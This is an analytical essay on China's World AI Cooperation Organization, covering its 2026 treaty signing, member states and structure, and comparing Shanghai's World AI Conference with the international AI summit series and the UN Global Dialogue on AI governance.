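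Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thought the promises of equality and diversity would matter to countries without their own frontier AI company, but doubted that China would put those promises ahead of its political interests. For example, Taiwan is building a language model on its own data and in traditional Chinese characters to depend less on Chinese models, and Costigan found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

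### How WAICO went from a speech to a treaty

Unlike these documents, WAICO required governments to decide whether to join. When Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, he warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. It remained a Chinese proposal for almost a year. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), no country formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony.

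On 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) names them all:

- **Asia (12):** Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan
- **Africa (10):** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia
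- **Latin America (4):** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela
- **Europe (3):** Belarus, Russia and Serbia

CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) places all 29 members in the Global South, although three are European. No country from the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies signed, and neither did India. Germany, South Korea and Qatar heard Ma's presentation in 2025 but did not join. Thailand's prime minister attended the opening, but Thailand was not among the 29.

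The governments that joined wanted different things from it. Cambodia's prime minister asked at the conference for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office for Central Asia. Dmitry Grigorenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that membership would help Russia promote its own AI products in foreign markets. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that are falling behind in AI, and had already made progress in Southeast Asia by offering capacity-building.

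WAICO's official purposes are broad. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organization meant to promote international cooperation and governance and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The Chair's Statement emphasizes helping the Global South catch up. The RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, gives a more technical list of three main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): aligning technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open source.

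WAICO is not part of the UN, although its agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative. However, in the Initiative China had supported discussions about an international AI institution within the UN framework, whereas WAICO is a separate body in a Chinese city with voluntary membership.

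The agreement sets up a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The Council can also admit observers. The Foreign Ministry's account of the agreement covers WAICO's legal status, aims, principles and headquarters, but mentions no duty on members to test AI models, limit them or report accidents. For now, members seem to be committing to an organization without accepting rules about AI.

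That could change. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, considers the possibility that WAICO will produce binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. The practical effect would depend on whether the Council could impose such rules on a member that voted against them. Countries that joined for training and computing power might be reluctant to allow this, and China, which has more AI companies to regulate than any other member, would have the most to lose from being outvoted.

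Soon after the ceremony, Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed the next day, as listed in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members. At least seven of ASEAN's 11 countries are now among them, which supports the diplomat's remark about Southeast Asia. Schaefer had written in July that the organization would need a broader range of members before its progress looked convincing. None of the new signatories is a rich democracy.

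Signing a treaty usually expresses an intention to join, and a state is bound only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first member to take this step, almost four months after the July ceremony, so saying the organization was "founded" in July still overstates what happened.

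Three days after the vote, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said WAICO was still being set up and that China would work to make it a functioning organization. It would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Guo invited more countries to join but did not say when the agreement would enter into force, and he announced no budget, first project or Secretariat head.

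## Did the change follow the international AI summits?

China took part in all four AI summits that other governments hosted while it was building up its own meeting in Shanghai. The Bletchley Park summit probably influenced when the Foreign Ministry joined the Shanghai conference. It had much less influence on the documents and organization that followed, which were shaped more by China's earlier policy and its search for partners in the Global South.

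### The two series on one timeline

The UK government announced the Bletchley summit on 7 June 2023 in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, so Chinese officials had almost five months' notice.

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2023 | Britain announces the Bletchley summit | – |
| July 2023 | WAIC, the last edition without a High-Level Meeting | 1 month |
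| October 2023 | Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative | 3 months |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | about 2 weeks |
| 6 May 2024 | China invites France to the High-Level Meeting | 6 months |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit | 15 days |
| 4–6 July 2024 | WAIC, with the first High-Level Meeting | 6 weeks |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit | 7 months |
| 26 July 2025 | WAIC opens and Li Qiang proposes WAICO | 5½ months |
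| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi summit | almost 7 months |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | 4½ months |
| 17–20 July 2026 | WAIC, with Xi as opening speaker | 10 days |

China had already planned a governance meeting at WAIC before ministers met in Seoul, so only the Bletchley summit came early enough to have prompted it. France and China issued a joint declaration on AI on 6 May 2024, during a state visit by Xi, according to Akin Gump's *France and China Sign Joint Declaration on AI* (2024). The same day, China said it was willing to join the summit France was planning for 2025 and invited France to a "high-level meeting" on AI governance at WAIC, Global Times reported.

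### What the summits produced and what China endorsed

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misuse or fail to control them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists China among those countries. But on the second day, ten countries and the EU met AI companies to discuss safety testing, and *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) does not include China in that group.

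The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration in Seoul, as the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that copies itself without human control. People from China's government, universities, civil society and companies attended the summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China signed neither text. Chinese experts in Shanghai had asked for oversight of self-replicating machines in 2018, so the subject alone is unlikely to be why China didn't sign.

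The Paris summit was broader. Its statement covered access to AI, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest, and included one short paragraph on safety. Xi sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as his special envoy, and China signed the statement. In all, 61 countries and regional blocs signed, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, but the United States and Britain refused. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance".

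Tsinghua's AI governance institute, I-AIIG (2026), reported that Vice Minister of Science and Technology Chen Jiachang spoke for China in New Delhi and presented Xi's Initiative. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists both China and the United States among the 92 endorsers of the summit's main result. The endorsers took note of voluntary charters, platforms and guidelines on topics such as skills and access to AI, and did not mention frontier AI. China has therefore endorsed the main result of every summit except Seoul, and the United States has endorsed every one except Paris.

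### Four explanations

Governance entered the conference at the first edition after Bletchley, as we would expect if Shanghai was reacting to the summits. China also had a motive, because twice in seven months it had attended a summit where a smaller group of participants issued a statement without it. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author went to side events in Paris, wrote that the Chinese delegation believed the United States had long tried to isolate China from AI governance. Some Chinese experts worried that their country might feel compelled to build a system of its own. Five months after the Paris summit, Li Qiang proposed WAICO.

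The British summit and the change in Shanghai could also have had a common cause. When Britain announced its summit, the G7 had just discussed AI, dozens of experts had compared its dangers to pandemics and nuclear weapons, and the UN Security Council was about to hold its first briefing on the subject. China might well have made AI governance part of its diplomacy that year even if Britain had never held a summit. The Shanghai Declaration also leaves out frontier AI, the main subject at Bletchley, which would be odd if the organizers wanted to imitate that summit. The omission is evidence only against imitation, because a country that wants to offer an alternative has less reason to copy the agenda.

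China may instead have been following its own course. If so, Chinese governance texts should predate the summits, and later ones should resemble them. There is good evidence for both. The safety initiative and Xi's letter of 2018 came before the summits, and the Shanghai Declaration draws on the 2023 Initiative. The Initiative's date does not prove that China moved first, because Britain had announced Bletchley more than four months earlier, and Chinese officials could have timed the Initiative to come out just before the summit. China's earlier policy also does not explain why the Foreign Ministry stayed out of the conference's first six editions and then joined the seventh.

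A strategy aimed at the UN and the Global South would probably produce outcome texts that support UN bodies and capacity-building. In the 2026 Chair's Statement, published by Jiemian, the chair backed the UN's Global Dialogue, its scientific panel and the General Assembly's resolution on capacity-building, but did not mention the summit series. By contrast, the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and named the 2025 WAIC as one of the "next AI milestones".

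Support for capacity-building proves little by itself, because governments also endorsed it at Bletchley and in Paris. WAICO's membership is better evidence, since only four of its 29 original signatories (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) had been represented at Bletchley. But China set up the new organization outside the UN, which does not fit a strategy centred purely on the UN.

The last explanation is that the United States left an opening for China. This can't account for the first High-Level Meeting, because the American government was still signing summit texts in Seoul six weeks earlier. It may help explain why China became more ambitious afterwards, since the American refusal in Paris came five months before Li's proposal. The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025, the same month as the proposal, so the plan probably came too late to prompt it. *Global Artificial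 Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026) notes that the plan includes leadership in international diplomacy and security, so it was not a plan to withdraw from international affairs.

Still, American officials have shown little interest in global institutions for AI. In New Delhi, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralized oversight and urged countries to build on American technology (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The United States prefers groups it leads, such as Pax Silica, an alliance on chip and AI supply chains that had 24 signatories by June 2026.

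WAIC has also drawn fewer well-known Americans. Thome records that Elon Musk took part until 2025 and that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, spoke that year, but neither came in 2026. American researchers and consultants still attended. The decline is clearest two years after the first High-Level Meeting, so it looks more like a result of worsening relations than a cause of the turn to governance.

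China most likely added a diplomatic meeting to its existing conference in response to the events of 2023, particularly the Bletchley summit, and based the meeting on policies it already had. The American position in 2025 then probably made a larger project, WAICO, more attractive. This account is inferred from dates and texts, not from a record of the decision, and Bletchley's influence is the least certain part.

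### People and ideas that moved between the series

The summits' influence is easier to trace among experts than among diplomats. Chinese institutions introduced CnAISDA in Paris five months before it ran the safety plenary in Shanghai. Geopolitechs expected its main role to be representing China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. China needed a body for such talks because the summits had made it normal for countries to have safety institutes.

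Brian Tse of Concordia AI attended the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. In Seoul, Tse asked ministers to agree on red lines for AI, test models for "early warning indicators" and prepare a response in case a model crossed a threshold. The risk framework that Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory published at WAIC fourteen months later uses the same ideas.

Yoshua Bengio led the scientific report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley, and a colleague of Tse's helped write the interim version. Bengio later signed the scientists' statement in Shanghai and now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. Liang Zheng, a vice dean at Tsinghua's institute, served on one of the working groups for the New Delhi summit and gave detailed advice on the summit's final documents.

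Some Chinese companies were also connected to the summits. Zhipu was already on the list of companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. Two days before the Paris summit, the organizers added MiniMax and 01.AI to the list on their website without announcing it.

### How the formats compare

| | WAIC | AI summit series |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Chinese ministries and Shanghai | A different country each time |
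| Regularity | Every year since 2018 | Every 6 to 12 months since 2023 |
| Governments present | About 80 countries and organizations at the 2026 High-Level Meeting | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley, over 100 countries in Paris |
| Company commitments | Chinese companies only | Companies from several countries |
| Frontier AI risk | Mostly in expert forums until 2026 | Central at Bletchley and Seoul, missing from the New Delhi Declaration |
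| Lasting institutions | WAICO, which is still being set up | AI safety institutes and an international scientific report |

China benefits from being the permanent host because it controls the invitations and the wording every year and can return to an unfinished project at the next conference, as it did with WAICO. In the summit series, each new host can change the subject, as France and India both did. But permanent hosting also gives other governments less reason to regard a Shanghai text as their own.

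The company commitments made in Seoul are stronger than the Chinese ones. Companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish how they would measure severe risks and to set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while the Chinese commitments include no such thresholds. Neither set is enforceable, which is why Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, called the summits "pageantry" that mostly produces symbolic declarations. The same criticism applies to most of what has come out of Shanghai. By the New Delhi summit, the companies' promises no longer concerned dangerous models. They agreed instead to publish data on how people use AI and to test their systems in more languages.

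The two series have also grown more alike. Shanghai's conference started as a trade fair and later brought in diplomats. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a "conference and expo" for perhaps a quarter of a million people, where safety had to compete with many other subjects. Some policymakers told Nolan it felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

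The summits and the Shanghai conference have even reversed positions on frontier AI. In February 2026 governments in New Delhi left it out of their declaration, and five months later the chair in Shanghai gave it a separate point. China can't have been following the summits on this, because by then they had largely dropped the subject. Xiaomeng Lu, writing in the same collection as Arcesati, has a more convincing explanation. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as a distant problem. Now that Chinese companies are close to the frontier and want foreign customers, China's leaders have to show that they take other countries' worries seriously.

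### Rival or complement?

On 6 and 7 July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was the first time all 193 member states had discussed AI together with companies, researchers and civil society. The UN's 40-member scientific panel presented its first report and deliberately made no policy recommendations. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasized adoption and economic growth.

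Before the meeting, the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. That helps explain why China's offer appeals to ministries in developing countries, even if researchers find it lacking in substance. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. WAICO is designed as a standing organization, so it could outlast the UN process that China says it supports.

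Kendra Schaefer considers WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. Schaefer thinks Xi is betting that countries that can't afford the best American models and had no part in writing the existing rules will prefer an alternative in Shanghai. China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organizations have not been very successful, but Schaefer finds this offer more attractive than most.

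In a report with colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin describes two readings of the new organization, WAICO. In the competitive reading, China wants to set standards and make countries dependent on it before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the complementary reading, WAICO would do much the same work as the UN secretary-general's proposed Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Graylin thinks the competitive reading is right about China's intentions and the complementary reading is right about what WAICO would do. He concludes that Western governments should engage with it, for example as observers.

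The Chinese government rejects the idea of a rival bloc. In the Chair's Statement, it affirmed the UN's central role, warned about fragmented governance and described WAICO as open to all countries and willing to work with other organizations. Yao and colleagues, who work at a Shanghai university, also call the UN the main channel for AI governance, but they describe WAICO more narrowly, as a platform "for the Global South".

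Countries so far do not seem to be dividing into two closed camps. Seventeen of WAICO's 29 original signatories had also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO in July. However, no major Western democracy has joined WAICO, though Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States all endorsed the New Delhi text, as did China. They are apparently willing to endorse a non-binding declaration alongside China but not to join an organization it hosts.

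Their absence does not prove that China wanted to keep them out, since Germany, for one, knew of the proposal and could have signed. Graylin's reading is persuasive on substance, because training and computing power are useful to a poor country whoever provides them, but intent is harder to judge. Graylin suggested watching for WAICO's first work programme and any link with the UN fund.
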